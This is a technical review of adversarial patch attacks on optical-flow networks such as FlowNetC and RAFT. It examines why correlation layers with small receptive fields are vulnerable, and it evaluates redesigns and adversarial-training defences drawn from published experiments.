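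In a matching network, the hole is the receptive field. Each layer widens it by the width of its kernel minus one, times the spacing of the grid on which the layer works. FlowNetC has a layer with a 7 × 7 kernel and two with 5 × 5 kernels before the correlation layer, and the grid spacing doubles each time, which gives

$$7 + 4 \times 2 + 4 \times 4 = 31 \text{ pixels.}$$

A 102-pixel patch can easily fill a 31 × 31 pixel receptive field. The receptive field is 106 pixels wide in RAFT and 631 pixels wide at PWC-Net's first correlation layer, so it includes some of the surrounding scene even when centered on the patch. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that this context keeps the matching scores concentrated on the correct match.

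### Tracing the damage to the correlation layer

FlowNetS is an encoder-decoder like FlowNetC, but it has no correlation layer. Schrodi and colleagues found that an optimised 102-pixel patch in its worst location raises FlowNetS's error from 14.33 to 17.35 pixels, an increase of about 3 pixels, compared with 41 for FlowNetC. This difference suggests that the encoder-decoder design is not the main cause of FlowNetC's vulnerability.

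The decoder may still make the damage worse. Ranjan and colleagues gave networks two identical copies of a noise image with a patch on it, so the true flow was zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the disturbance spread across the whole grid as the encoder shrank the grid, and the decoder layers that enlarge the grid again amplified the disturbance. This fits Schrodi and colleagues' account, in which the false signal starts in the correlation layer and later layers spread it.

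To find out where the signal starts, Schrodi and colleagues compared FlowNetC's features with and without an attack. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of data lie. The discrepancy was 0.246 before the correlation layer and 3.331 after it. In PWC-Net and RAFT, it hardly changed across the layer. These measurements show where the features diverge, but not whether the divergence causes the flow errors.

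To test this, they first pasted a 102-pixel patch of random noise onto each pair of frames, ran FlowNetC and saved its features. Then they put an adversarial patch in the same place and ran the network again, but swapped in the saved features at one point in the network. The average endpoint errors were as follows.

| Features replaced | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 25.95 |
| Those entering the correlation layer | 11.31 |
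| Those that bypass the correlation layer | 28.36 |
| The correlation layer's output | 12.67 |

Replacing the output of the correlation layer removes nearly all of the damage. FlowNetC also passes some features from the first frame around this layer, and replacing those doesn't help at all, so most of the damage passes through the correlation scores. The layer itself isn't necessarily faulty, since it only multiplies and adds the features it receives from the encoder. Replacing these input features works slightly better than replacing the layer's output, which suggests that the encoder is a good place to repair the network.

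### A striped patch drawn by hand

If repetition misleads the network, an attacker shouldn't need to optimise the patch. Schrodi and colleagues drew a round patch with thin black and white vertical stripes and tested it on seven networks, including their redesigned one, Robust FlowNetC. The errors for the 102-pixel version are below.

| Network | No patch | Median location | Worst location |
|---|---|---|---|
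| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 9.95 | 9.60 | 13.08 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 14.64 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.08 | 21.63 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 23.28 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |

At the worst location, the stripes harm FlowNetC almost as much as the best optimised patch of the same size, which raises its error to 52.66. At 153 pixels the stripes do slightly more harm, with an error of 52.27 against 51.99 for the optimised patch. FlowNetC is also the only network whose error doubles at the median location. An attacker needs no access to the network to use the stripes.

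The results for smaller patches also fit the explanation. A 25-pixel patch can't fill FlowNetC's 31-pixel receptive field, and the striped version raises the median error by only 0.16 pixels. A 51-pixel patch is just large enough to fill the field, and it raises the median error by 4.31 pixels. But an optimised patch may not need to fill the field. The 25-pixel patches of 2019 doubled FlowNetC's error, although that test used wrongly scaled images.

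In their supplement, Schrodi and colleagues varied the stripes to find out what makes them harmful to FlowNetC. Thin stripes do more harm than thick ones, and vertical or horizontal stripes do more harm than diagonal ones. Other colour pairs, such as red and blue, also work, though some are weaker. The error at the worst location rises steeply as the contrast between the two colours increases.

A patch's harm depends on contrast as well as repetition. Pale grey stripes on white repeat just as regularly as black ones but do less harm, probably because the tied scores equal the squared length of the feature vector, and faint stripes produce short feature vectors. A high-contrast pattern produces high scores that can outweigh those from the rest of the scene.

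A result from Scheurer and colleagues is consistent with this. Their hand-made checkerboard is at least as repetitive as stripes, but it changes FlowNetC's flow outside the patch by only 1.19 pixels, compared with 73.74 for an optimised patch. One possible reason is that a checkerboard's brightness varies most strongly along the diagonals, where stripes are least effective. The size of the squares may matter too. In the published results, some high-contrast repeated patterns break FlowNetC, while others are nearly harmless.

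It is also less certain that optimised patches work the same way as the stripes. Schrodi and colleagues point out that optimised patches contain visible repeated patterns. Similar patterns appeared when they optimised faint perturbations to work on any image pair, at least for PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC. But they didn't measure how much of an optimised patch's effect comes from the repetition. The best evidence for a shared cause is that the redesign protects against both the stripes and optimised patches.

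### Robust FlowNetC

The redesign changes only the encoder before the correlation layer. Schrodi and colleagues replaced FlowNetC's 5 × 5 kernels with 3 × 3 ones and used four convolutional layers at each of the three resolutions, where FlowNetC has one. With one layer per resolution, the smaller kernels would give a receptive field of 19 pixels. Each extra layer per resolution adds 4 + 8 + 16 = 28 pixels, so four give 19 + 3 × 28 = 103 pixels.

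Schrodi and colleagues also trained the network with a newer recipe, taken mostly from RAFT. It includes a different optimiser (AdamW), a learning rate that rises and then falls, limits on the size of the gradients, and RAFT's random changes to the training images. They trained for 600,000 steps on FlyingChairs, a synthetic dataset of chairs moving over photographs, and for 300,000 steps on FlyingThings3D, which contains other moving objects. None of the images came from KITTI. They saw the patch as a difficult matching problem and expected a network that matched better to resist patches better too.

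The retrained network is more accurate than FlowNetC on clean images, with an error of 9.95 compared with 11.50. The striped 102-pixel patch raises its error to 13.08 at the worst location, while FlowNetC's rises to 46.12. The best patches optimised against the new weights do slightly less harm than the stripes, reaching 12.16 with the usual cosine objective and 12.54 with one that maximises the squared change in the flow. In example images where the patch moves by up to 50 pixels and rotates freely between frames, the flow around it stays largely correct, but the network misjudges the rotation of the patch itself.

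The network had never been trained on patches, so its robustness to these attacks can't come from memorising particular patterns, which is always a possible explanation when a network is trained on patches.

Scheurer and colleagues tested both networks independently and optimised new patches for each network and dataset. Their result on KITTI was similar, and their supplement extends the comparison to other datasets. The table gives the average change in the flow outside the patch, in pixels. HD1K contains real road scenes, Sintel comes from an animated film, and Driving contains computer-generated streets. The "final" versions include effects such as blur.

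| Dataset | FlowNetC | Robust FlowNetC |
|---|---|---|
| HD1K | 67.24 | 0.23 |
| Spring | 69.64 | 0.17 |
| Sintel, clean | 67.84 | 0.84 |
| Sintel, final | 68.71 | 1.60 |
| Driving, clean | 3.64 | 5.94 |
| Driving, final | 93.15 | 4.72 |

The clean version of Driving is the exception, but the optimiser probably failed to find a strong patch for FlowNetC there. A patch that also had to be smooth enough to evade the ILP defence changed FlowNetC's output by 5.34 pixels, more than the unrestricted patch did. Robust FlowNetC is also more accurate than FlowNetC on clean images from all of these datasets.

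### Receptive field, depth or training recipe?

Robust FlowNetC differs from FlowNetC in its receptive field, the number and size of its layers, and its training, so comparing the two can't show which change helped. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the receptive field. To test this, they built six encoders with receptive fields of 19, 31, 47, 75, 87 and 103 pixels and optimised ten patches of each size against each network.

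The error at the worst location generally falls as the field grows, but it has peaks at 31 and 87 pixels, the field sizes of the two encoders with 5 × 5 kernels. The network with a 19-pixel field did better than the one with a 31-pixel field, so field size can't be all that matters. Depth might explain the peak at 87 pixels, because that encoder has six layers while the 75-pixel one has nine. It can't explain the peak at 31, because the 19-pixel and 31-pixel encoders both have three layers. Among the encoders with 3 × 3 kernels, a larger field always comes with more layers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of field size and depth.

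The new training recipe alone is unlikely to explain the robustness. The network in the series with the 31-pixel field uses FlowNetC's own encoder, and Schrodi and colleagues presumably retrained it with the new recipe, since they plot the original FlowNetC separately. It was still more vulnerable than its neighbours in the series.

In a different experiment, Schrodi and colleagues enlarged the field without adding layers by using dilation in FlowNetC's encoder. Dilation leaves gaps between the pixels that a kernel combines, so the same number of weights covers a wider area. They tried dilation rates of 2, 4 and 8, and the errors under attack fell. At a rate of 8, optimised patches did hardly more harm than random noise, and the error with patches at their worst location was less than half that of the unmodified FlowNetC. This is the best evidence that the size of the field itself matters.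 But the error on images without patches rose from 11.50 to 18.81, so they recommend adding layers instead.

They also tried the reverse, making RAFT vulnerable. They gave it FlowNetC's encoder and removed RAFT's context encoder, which passes features of the first frame to the later steps without matching them. They trained the variants with RAFT's usual procedure, so the training procedure can't explain the differences. The errors below are for the striped 102-pixel patch.

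| RAFT variant | No patch | Median location | Worst location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |
| No context encoder | 6.88 | 6.43 | 10.09 |
| FlowNetC's encoder | 5.84 | 5.78 | 10.50 |
| Both changes | 6.33 | 7.03 | 19.12 |

With both changes, the patch adds 12.79 pixels at the worst location, compared with 2.83 for the original. The increase is 4.66 with only FlowNetC's encoder substituted and 3.21 with only the context encoder removed. A small field before the correlation layer therefore makes the network much more vulnerable when it has no other source of information about the scene.

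At the median location, the patch adds only 0.70 pixels even for the most vulnerable variant, much less than for FlowNetC. RAFT's later stages, which repeatedly correct the flow, may limit the damage in most places. Schrodi and colleagues report results only for the striped patch on these variants, so an optimised patch might do more harm.

Together, the experiments make a good case that FlowNetC fails because its encoder gives the correlation layer too little context. They don't establish a safe size for the receptive field, and they suggest that the kernels, depth and paths around the correlation layer all matter.

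### Newer networks

Nobody appears to have published a test of this explanation on flow networks from 2024 to 2026. If it is correct, the many recent networks with deep encoders should resist striped patches. The results of Scheurer and colleagues for RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer are consistent with it, although all three networks are older. They also found that, on the final version of Sintel, an optimised patch changes GMA's flow outside the patch by 4.72 pixels, compared with 0.43 for RAFT. GMA adds a step to RAFT that shares motion information between distant parts of the image, and this step might also spread errors beyond the patch. The difference doesn't appear on every dataset, and nobody seems to have investigated it.

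Such a test could compare SEA-RAFT, a successor of RAFT, with the variants that Kiefhaber, Roth and Schaub-Meyer (2025) trained in *Removing Cost Volumes from Optical Flow Estimators*. They removed the cost volume from these variants partway through training. The variant closest to SEA-RAFT has an error of 0.62 pixels on Spring, compared with 0.54 for SEA-RAFT, and a variant with a stronger context encoder reaches 0.51. If ambiguous matches cause the damage, a striped patch should do less harm to the networks without a cost volume. SEA-RAFT may already be too robust for the difference to show, and the tester would then have to weaken its encoder first, as Schrodi and colleagues did with RAFT. Kiefhaber and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and memory use, but not robustness to patches.

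Natural repetition is still a problem for newer networks. *Rethinking RAFT for Efficient Optical Flow* (2024) proposes changes to RAFT to deal with repetitive patterns. In *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026) filmed 250 pairs of frames with repeated textures and marked five points by hand in each. Among the strongest networks, those that rank high on repeated textures tend to rank lower on scenes with changing light or hidden objects. But these textures are ordinary parts of the scene rather than adversarial patches, and errors at a few marked points don't show whether a false match spreads across the image.

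### What the redesign leaves exposed

Every network in the striped-patch table has a higher error with the patch at the worst location than without a patch. RAFT's error rises by almost half, from 5.86 to 8.69, and FlowNetS's error rises by 5.77 pixels even though it has no correlation layer for the patch to mislead. Schrodi and colleagues found that patches can be especially harmful in parts of the image with large motion, such as around a fast-moving car.

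Schrodi and colleagues don't report a noise-patch control for Robust FlowNetC, so it's unclear how much of the rise in its error from 9.95 to 13.08 comes from the stripes. They compare the remaining errors to those flow networks make in difficult scenes anyway.

A larger receptive field also doesn't protect against every kind of attack. Faint perturbations fitted to a particular pair of images still severely disrupt Robust FlowNetC, PWC-Net and RAFT. Schrodi and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning to counter these perturbations.

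## How adversarial training with patches works

Schrodi and colleagues replaced FlowNetC's architecture, but an engineer who can't do that can train the network on adversarial patches instead. Existing patches may lose their effect as the network's weights change, so adversarial training generates new ones throughout.

### Training against a worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give a flow network $F_\theta$ the lowest average loss:

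$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(I_1, I_2, f^*)}\big[L\big(F_\theta(I_1, I_2),\, f^*\big)\big].$$

$I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two frames, $f^*$ is the true flow between them, and $L$ is a measure of error such as the endpoint error. Adversarial training adds an attacker who may put a patch into both frames first:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(I_1, I_2, f^*)}\Big[\max_{p,\,l,\,\delta}\; L\big(F_\theta(A(I_1, p, l_1, \delta_1),\, A(I_2, p, l_2, \delta_2)),\; y\big)\Big].$$

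$A$ applies a transformation $\delta$, such as a rotation or a change of size, to a patch with pixel colours $p$ and pastes it into a frame at location $l$. $l$ and $\delta$ have a subscript for each frame because the patch may move. The attacker can use any valid colours. The target $y$ equals the true flow $f^*$ outside the patch and the patch's own motion inside it.

In this version the attacker makes a new patch for every pair of frames. A poster has to work on whatever scene the camera records, which is a different problem:

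$$\min_\theta\; \max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{(I_1, I_2, f^*),\, l,\, \delta}\big[L\big(F_\theta(A(I_1, p, l_1, \delta_1),\, A(I_2, p, l_2, \delta_2)),\; y\big)\big].$$

For any given network, the worst universal patch can't do more damage on average than patches tailored to each scene, because an attacker who can tailor the patch could always use the universal one instead. A network with a low loss in the image-specific problem should therefore resist universal patches too. But this only follows if training finds the most damaging patch for each scene. A few gradient steps usually find weaker patches, and a low loss on those doesn't show that the network would resist stronger ones.

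### One update, step by step

In practice, the trainer holds the weights fixed while improving the patch, then holds the patch fixed while improving the weights. With image-specific patches, one update goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of frame pairs with their true flow, and leave half of the pairs clean.
2. For each of the other pairs, choose where the patch appears in the first frame, its size and rotation, and how it moves to the second frame.
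3. Fill the patch with starting colours, which can be random noise, a piece of a photograph or a patch left over from an earlier update.
4. Paste the patch into both frames and write its motion into the target flow.
5. Run the network, compute the loss, and compute how the loss changes with each of the patch's pixels. Move every colour value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the valid range.
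6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the patch has gone through $K$ such steps.
7. Run the network on the attacked and the clean pairs, and update the weights to lower the average loss.
8. Continue with the next batch.

Step 5 is projected gradient descent (PGD) restricted to the patch, also called masked PGD. *PatchZero* (2022), a defence that detects patches and blanks them out, also uses masked PGD to generate its training examples.

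The number of steps $K$ times the step size $\alpha$ limits how far a colour can move from its starting value. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used 20 steps of 0.003 when they tried to train stereo networks this way, with colours running from 0 to 1. If each patch started afresh, its colours could move by at most 0.06, or about 15 of the 255 brightness levels, which is far too little to turn random noise into high-contrast stripes.

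### Augmentation, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Patch augmentation leaves out the inner steps of adversarial training. The trainer takes patches from a fixed collection, or generates them from a recipe, and pastes them into the training images. The network can learn to match these patterns correctly or to keep them from disturbing the rest of the flow. Whether it copes with other patterns depends on how varied the collection is. The patches don't get harder once the network has learned to handle them.

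Adversarial fine-tuning includes the inner attack steps but starts from a trained network and runs for perhaps a few thousand updates. Because the patches change with the weights, memorising a few patterns isn't enough. The network still learns to resist only the kinds of patches the inner attack finds. A short run probably adjusts existing features more than it creates new ones.

In adversarial training from scratch, the network learns to match images and to resist patches at the same time. It therefore has the best chance of developing different features in its early layers, but training takes hundreds of thousands of updates.

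None of these methods changes the architecture, which limits how much they can help FlowNetC. When a striped patch fills the receptive field, the matching scores are equal whatever the weights are, so training can't make them differ. It could still weaken the encoder's response to stripes, which would lower all the scores together, or teach the later layers to ignore a wide area of equal scores.

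### Placing the patch in two images

Putting a sticker next to a traffic sign doesn't change the picture's label, but it does change the correct flow field, because the sticker has its own motion. The trainer therefore has to decide what that motion is.

The simplest choice is a stationary patch with a target flow of zero, but the trainer should vary the motion so that the network doesn't just learn to output zero at every patch.

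Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the transformations that carry a point on the patch to its positions in the first and second frames. A point at $\mathbf{x}$ in the first frame reappears at $M_2 M_1^{-1}\mathbf{x}$, which makes the target flow there

$$y(\mathbf{x}) = M_2 M_1^{-1}\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}.$$

If the patch shifts by (12, −3) without rotating, the target is (12, −3) at every point on the patch. If it also rotates clockwise by 10 degrees about its centre, the target varies from point to point. At the right-hand edge of a 102-pixel patch, 51 pixels from the centre, the rotation adds about (−0.8, 8.9), and the target becomes (11.2, 5.9). If the target left out the rotation, training would penalise the network for a correct output there.

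The patch can also follow the surface behind it, like a poster on a wall. Liu and colleagues place patches this way in stereo images. With true disparity $d$, the pixel in row $h$ and column $w$ of the right image takes its colour from column $w + d$ of the patch as it appears in the left image:

$$\hat I^R[h, w] = \hat P[h,\, w + d[h, w]].$$

If the disparity is 20 pixels, the part of the patch at column 420 in the left image appears at column 400 in the right image. The patch has the same depth as the scene under it, so the true disparity map stays valid. The method requires a disparity for every pixel the patch covers, but KITTI's laser scans have gaps.

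Liu and colleagues point out that most earlier attacks on stereo networks changed the left and right images separately, which no printed object can do. A network trained on such patches might learn to recognise regions that have no counterpart in the other image, but a real patch appears in both.

The trainer can leave the pixels under the patch out of the loss, which avoids having to choose a target for them. The network can then output anything there, and training protects only the rest of the image.

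Keeping the patch in the loss gives it slightly more weight than its share of the image area. A round patch 102 pixels across covers about 1.7% of a 1280 × 384 image. The trainer knows the patch's motion at every pixel, so if only half of the remaining pixels have true-flow labels, the patch supplies about 3.3% of the labelled pixels.

### Scarce labels and clean images

Training for 6,000 updates with one image pair per update uses each of KITTI 2015's 200 labelled pairs 30 times, so the network may overfit to these scenes even if every patch is new.

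One way to get more data is to run the original network on unlabelled video and use its clean output as the target (a pseudo-label), as Ranjan and colleagues did to make patches. A wrong label does more harm in training than in an attack. At the corner of the road sign from the first section, the true flow was (12, −3) and the network's output was (9, 1). With (9, 1) as the target, a retrained network that output the true flow would have a loss of 5 pixels. Training with pseudo-labels therefore makes the network reproduce its old output, including the errors, when a patch is present. The patch then changes the output less, but the error can at best fall to roughly that of the original network without a patch.

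The pseudo-labels should come from a frozen copy of the network. If they came from the network being trained, it could reach zero loss by outputting the same flow field for every input.

Synthetic images, such as those Schrodi and colleagues used for Robust FlowNetC, don't have this problem, because the program that draws them can output the motion of every pixel. Researchers can also skip labels and score the network by how well its matches reproduce the other image, as they do for single-camera depth networks. On a striped patch, however, a match that is off by a whole stripe period reproduces the image just as well as the correct one.

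The clean half of the batch is meant to preserve accuracy on clean images. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) weight the average losses on clean and attacked images equally. Their image classifiers were about as accurate on clean images as normally trained ones, or slightly more so. They suggest that patched images look so different from clean ones that learning to handle them doesn't reduce clean accuracy. This explanation may not apply to flow networks, which also have to match the clean parts of a patched image across frames.

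### The cost of the inner steps

Almost all of the extra computation comes from running the network forwards and backwards. An update with $K$ inner steps needs $K + 1$ of these passes: $K$ to improve the patch and one to improve the weights. The table applies this formula to several kinds of training, using 20 inner steps. It assumes 6,000 updates, as in Liu and colleagues' stereo experiments, except for training from scratch, where it uses the 900,000 updates of Robust FlowNetC's schedule.

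| Training | Passes per update | Updates | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with or without patch augmentation | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 21 | 6,000 | 126,000 |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 21 | 900,000 | 18.9 million |
| Fine-tuning with a new universal patch for every update (2,500 steps each) | 2,501 | 6,000 | 15 million |

If ordinary training from scratch took four days, the adversarial version would take twelve weeks. Leaving half of each batch clean nearly halves the computation, because the inner steps then process only half of the images. For adversarial fine-tuning, this reduces the total from 126,000 full passes to the equivalent of 66,000.

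Adversarial training can also take less time than the formula predicts. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) report that ordinary training of an image classifier took about 11 hours on one graphics processor. The formula gives 66 hours for adversarial training with five inner steps, but theirs took about two days.

Attacks that don't use gradients are usually too slow for the inner loop. Liu and colleagues' attack, PatchHunter, searches through combinations of shapes, colours and textures, and needs hundreds of trials to find an effective one. At 800 trials per update, 6,000 updates would require 4.8 million trials. An attack fast enough for the inner loop is therefore weaker than one that someone could run against the finished network over a few days.

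### When the training attack is too weak

Researchers have worked on this problem mainly for networks that classify images or detect objects. The experiments in the rest of this section show how patch training fails and which remedies have worked on other tasks, but none shows an effect on optical flow.

Rao and colleagues focused on where to place the patch. They trained classifiers from scratch on two sets of small images, CIFAR10 (ten kinds of objects and animals) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic signs). An 8 × 8 pixel patch could appear anywhere in the 32 × 32 pixel image except over the centre. After each of the 25 inner steps, they tried moving the patch by two pixels and kept the move if it raised the loss. The full version of the method tried all four directions at each step, while a faster version tried one at random.

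They then attacked each finished network with new patches made against its final weights. For each test image, they made 30 attempts of 100 steps and three of 1,000 steps, from different random starts. The test attack searched for the patch location in all four directions. The percentages below are the share of images that the network got wrong without a patch or in at least one attempt.

| Patches in training | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
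|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Random noise, random location | 99.9 | 79.9 |
| Optimised, always in the same corner | 85.1 | 93.9 |
| Optimised, random location | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Optimised, location search in one direction | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Optimised, location search in four directions | 45.1 | 10.6 |

Training with random-noise patches hardly helped on CIFAR10, so the gains there came from optimising the patches, not from covering part of the image. On the traffic signs, a network trained with patches in one corner was wrong on only 3.0% of the images when the test patches were in that corner, but on 85.6% when they appeared at random locations.

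Location search isn't always the best use of computing time. When Rao and colleagues dropped it and doubled the number of inner steps to 50, the error on CIFAR10 fell to 35.7%, lower than anything in the table. On GTSRB, the same change raised the error slightly, to 20.0%. For flow, location probably matters a lot, since FlowNetC's error with a 102-pixel patch is about twice as high at the worst location as at a random one. But the search would need larger moves, because two pixels is a sixteenth of the width of Rao and colleagues' images, and the same fraction of a KITTI frame is 80 pixels.

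The measured robustness depended heavily on the length of the test attack. The CIFAR10 network trained on randomly placed patches misclassified 18.1% of the images after attacks of 100 steps with three starts, and 57.2% after 1,000 steps. Because the 100-step attack was already four times as long as the one used in training, a tester could easily have stopped there and reported that the network was robust.

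### One patch, or a thousand

Rao and colleagues also tried universal patches that pushed CIFAR10 images towards one class. The error fell from 74.8% for the normally trained network to 9.1% for the network trained with the full location search. This is consistent with the argument that training on image-specific patches should also protect against universal ones.

Metzen and colleagues found the opposite. They used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and larger patches that cover about 14% of the image. Their network trained on image-specific patches classified only 6% of images correctly under the strongest universal patches. This may be partly because its training patches were barely optimised. Metzen and colleagues drew the step size at random between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so half of the steps were smaller than about 0.003. Five such steps change a colour by less than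 0.016, so about half of the patches remained practically random noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because another method, in which all images in a batch share a patch, did no better even though its steps were large enough to reach any colour.

Their remedy is meta adversarial training. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so a patch that was strong recently is a good starting point for finding the next one. Metzen and colleagues keep a stock of 1,000 patches, each of which starts as a shrunken training image. Each patch has its own step size and a class it pushes the classifier towards, to stop the patches from all turning into the same pattern. The procedure for each training image is as follows.

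1. Pick five patches from the stock at random and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
2. Improve a copy of it with five gradient steps, which turns the stored patch $\Xi$ into a stronger patch $\xi$.
3. Update the network's weights on the image with $\xi$ in it.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one: $\Xi \leftarrow 0.75\,\Xi + 0.25\,\xi$.

Over many updates, the stored patches become far more optimised than five steps could make them. An older method, universal adversarial training, keeps a single patch and replaces it after one gradient step.

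To test the networks, Metzen and colleagues made new universal patches with 2,500 gradient steps and tried many step sizes for each network. Some patches started as random noise, some as pieces of photographs, and some as patches that had worked at earlier stages of training. Others could contain only smooth patterns. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

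| Training | No patch | Patches starting as noise | Patches starting as photographs | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Image-specific patches | 57 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| One universal patch | 49 | 41 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000 patches, starting as noise | 58 | 56 | 32 | 23 |
| 1,000 patches, starting as photographs | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 |

The network trained on one universal patch looks fairly robust when all the test patches start as noise, as its training patch did. Its accuracy falls from 41% to 9% when the test patches start as photographs, although the attack otherwise uses the same kind of gradient search. Training on a large stock of patches reduces this gap, and starting the training patches as photographs nearly closes it. The tests are demanding, but the network trained on patches that began as photographs had an advantage because some of the test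 patches began the same way. Metzen and colleagues didn't test it on hand-drawn patterns such as stripes.

They also trained a traffic-light detector. This task is closer to optical flow because a small patch in a large road scene can cause errors outside the area it covers. The patch covered 0.45% of the image. Performance was measured by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed lights and false detections. New patches lowered the ordinary detector's score from 0.41 to 0.09. The score under attack was 0.26 after training with one universal patch and 0.38 after meta adversarial training with photographs as starting points.

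A flow network has no classes, so a trainer copying this method would need another way to keep the patches different. The trainer might give each patch a direction in which to push the flow.

### When the patches are too much alike

Another approach is to make a varied collection of patches in advance and use it to augment the training data, but making the patches takes a long time. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) needed 49.4 hours to make one universal patch meant to hide objects from YOLOv5, an object-detection network.

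Lee and colleagues' method, incremental patch generation, optimises a patch for 200 rounds on a random sample of about 550 images from a set of more than 23,000, then saves the result. It then draws a new sample, resets the learning rate and continues from the saved patch. They made 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or one every four and a half hours. On average, these patches hid 60.0% of the objects from the detector, compared with 66.9% for the single patch that took two days to make. They also found that the features the detector computes from patched images were spread more widely for the new patches.

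They then trained the detector on 50 of these patches, with equal amounts of clean and patched data. They call this adversarial training, but in the terms used here it is patch augmentation, because the patches didn't change as the detector learned. The table shows the share of objects the detector missed.

| Patches in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
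| Optimised, used in training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| Optimised, made again after training | 62.1% | 58.8% |

The detector learned to cope with the patches in the collection, but when Lee and colleagues ran the same attack on the retrained detector, the new patches worked almost as well as the old ones had before retraining. They describe the result as a significant improvement in robustness, although the improvement against the new patches was 3.3 percentage points.

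The random-noise row makes the training look less effective. Before training, noise already hid 52.5% of the objects and optimising the patch added only about 10 percentage points, which suggests that most of the damage came from covering things up. After training, optimisation added 41 points. The detector had learned to detect objects despite ordinary obstructions, but a new optimised patch cancelled nearly all of that benefit.

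On a strict version of mean average precision, the retrained detector scored 0.755 with the training patches in view but only 0.468 on clean images. Patches shouldn't make detection easier, so the two tests probably used different images, and some of the patched ones may have come from the training set. That would inflate the result for known patches, but the result for new patches would still be poor.

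More variety in ordinary image changes doesn't seem to make up for a lack of variety in patches. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) studied detectors, programs that only decide whether an image contains a patch. They trained each detector on one of ten patches and tested it on that patch or on the other nine. The best detector for known patches was right about 99% of the time. A different detector did best on new patches, averaging about 80% on one set of photographs and 77% on another.

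One detector was right on 85% of images in the test with new patches. Adding random combinations of image changes to its training raised this to 86%, as did adding strong changes of colour and geometry, while blanking out parts of the image lowered it to 83%. When the test images contained noise as well as new patches, the detector scored 80% without any of these standard augmentations and between 78% and 81% with each of them.

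Kumar and Agarwal also report that adding random noise to the training images lowered accuracy from 85.26% to 79.81%. The comparison appears uneven, because the higher figure comes from test images without noise and the lower one from test images with it. The detector trained without noise also scored about 80% on noisy images, so training with noise probably made little difference.

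## Fine-tuning optical-flow networks on adversarial images

Researchers have retrained optical-flow networks on faint perturbations and on artificial snow. We know of no published study in which someone trained a flow network on patches and then attacked it with re-optimised ones. The existing experiments are only indirect evidence about patches, but they show the drawbacks of this kind of training for a flow network and how well it works against attacks not used in training.

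### Training on faint perturbations

Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned RAFT, PWC-Net and their own Robust FlowNetC on images with faint perturbations, which they recomputed with I-FGSM during training. They used 194 frame pairs from KITTI 2012, shrunk to 640 × 256 pixels. Each update used one pair twice, once clean and once attacked. Each pair came up about 155 times over 30,000 updates, with no random cropping or recolouring to add variety.

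They trained a separate copy of each network for each of four perturbation limits, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 (about 0.5, 1.3, 2.6 and 5 of the 255 brightness levels). The attack always moved in steps of 0.002, so it could reach the smallest limit in one step but needed at least ten to reach the largest.

Schrodi and colleagues then computed new perturbations on KITTI 2015 images. All three networks had become more robust, especially the copies trained on stronger perturbations. But training at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ gave no significant protection at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. They published the errors under attack only as curves. The plot's scale runs to about 40 pixels for RAFT and 120 for PWC-Net, so at least one fine-tuned copy of each still failed badly, most likely the one trained on the weakest perturbations.

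The fine-tuned networks also resisted MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, under the same perturbation limits as before. Schrodi and colleagues set the momentum to 0.47, so a gradient from three steps earlier counts for only about a tenth as much as the current one ($0.47^3 \approx 0.10$). This result makes it less likely that the networks had only learned to resist plain I-FGSM, but it provides little evidence about how they would handle other kinds of attack.

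### The loss of clean accuracy

Schrodi and colleagues write that the training had "little negative effect" on accuracy, except for Robust FlowNetC. Their figures for RAFT on clean images don't support this very well.

| Strength of training perturbations | RAFT's clean error (pixels) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.47 | – |
| 0.002 | 5.96 | 9% |
| 0.005 | 7.13 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 8.96 | 64% |
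| 0.02 | 10.15 | 86% |

A 9% increase in error is arguably small, but the copy of the network with that increase still fails under strong perturbations. Protection at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ would require accepting a much larger loss of accuracy.

For protection against patches, this would be a bad trade even if it worked. The most damaging optimised patch that Schrodi and colleagues report for RAFT raises its error by 3.15 pixels at the worst location. Fine-tuning at the two highest strengths raises the average error on clean images by 3.49 and 4.68 pixels. (The comparison is rough, because the patch tests used larger images.)

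It isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy comes from the perturbations. RAFT had never trained on KITTI before fine-tuning, and training on 194 real road scenes with true flow would normally make it more accurate on other road scenes. In that case, the right baseline is lower than 5.47, and the perturbations did more harm than the table suggests. But KITTI 2012 contains only static scenes, so 155 passes over it might have made RAFT worse at the moving cars in KITTI 2015. A copy fine-tuned in the same way on clean images would settle this, but Schrodi and colleagues don't report one. The differences between the four copies are easier to interpret because only the perturbation strength varied.

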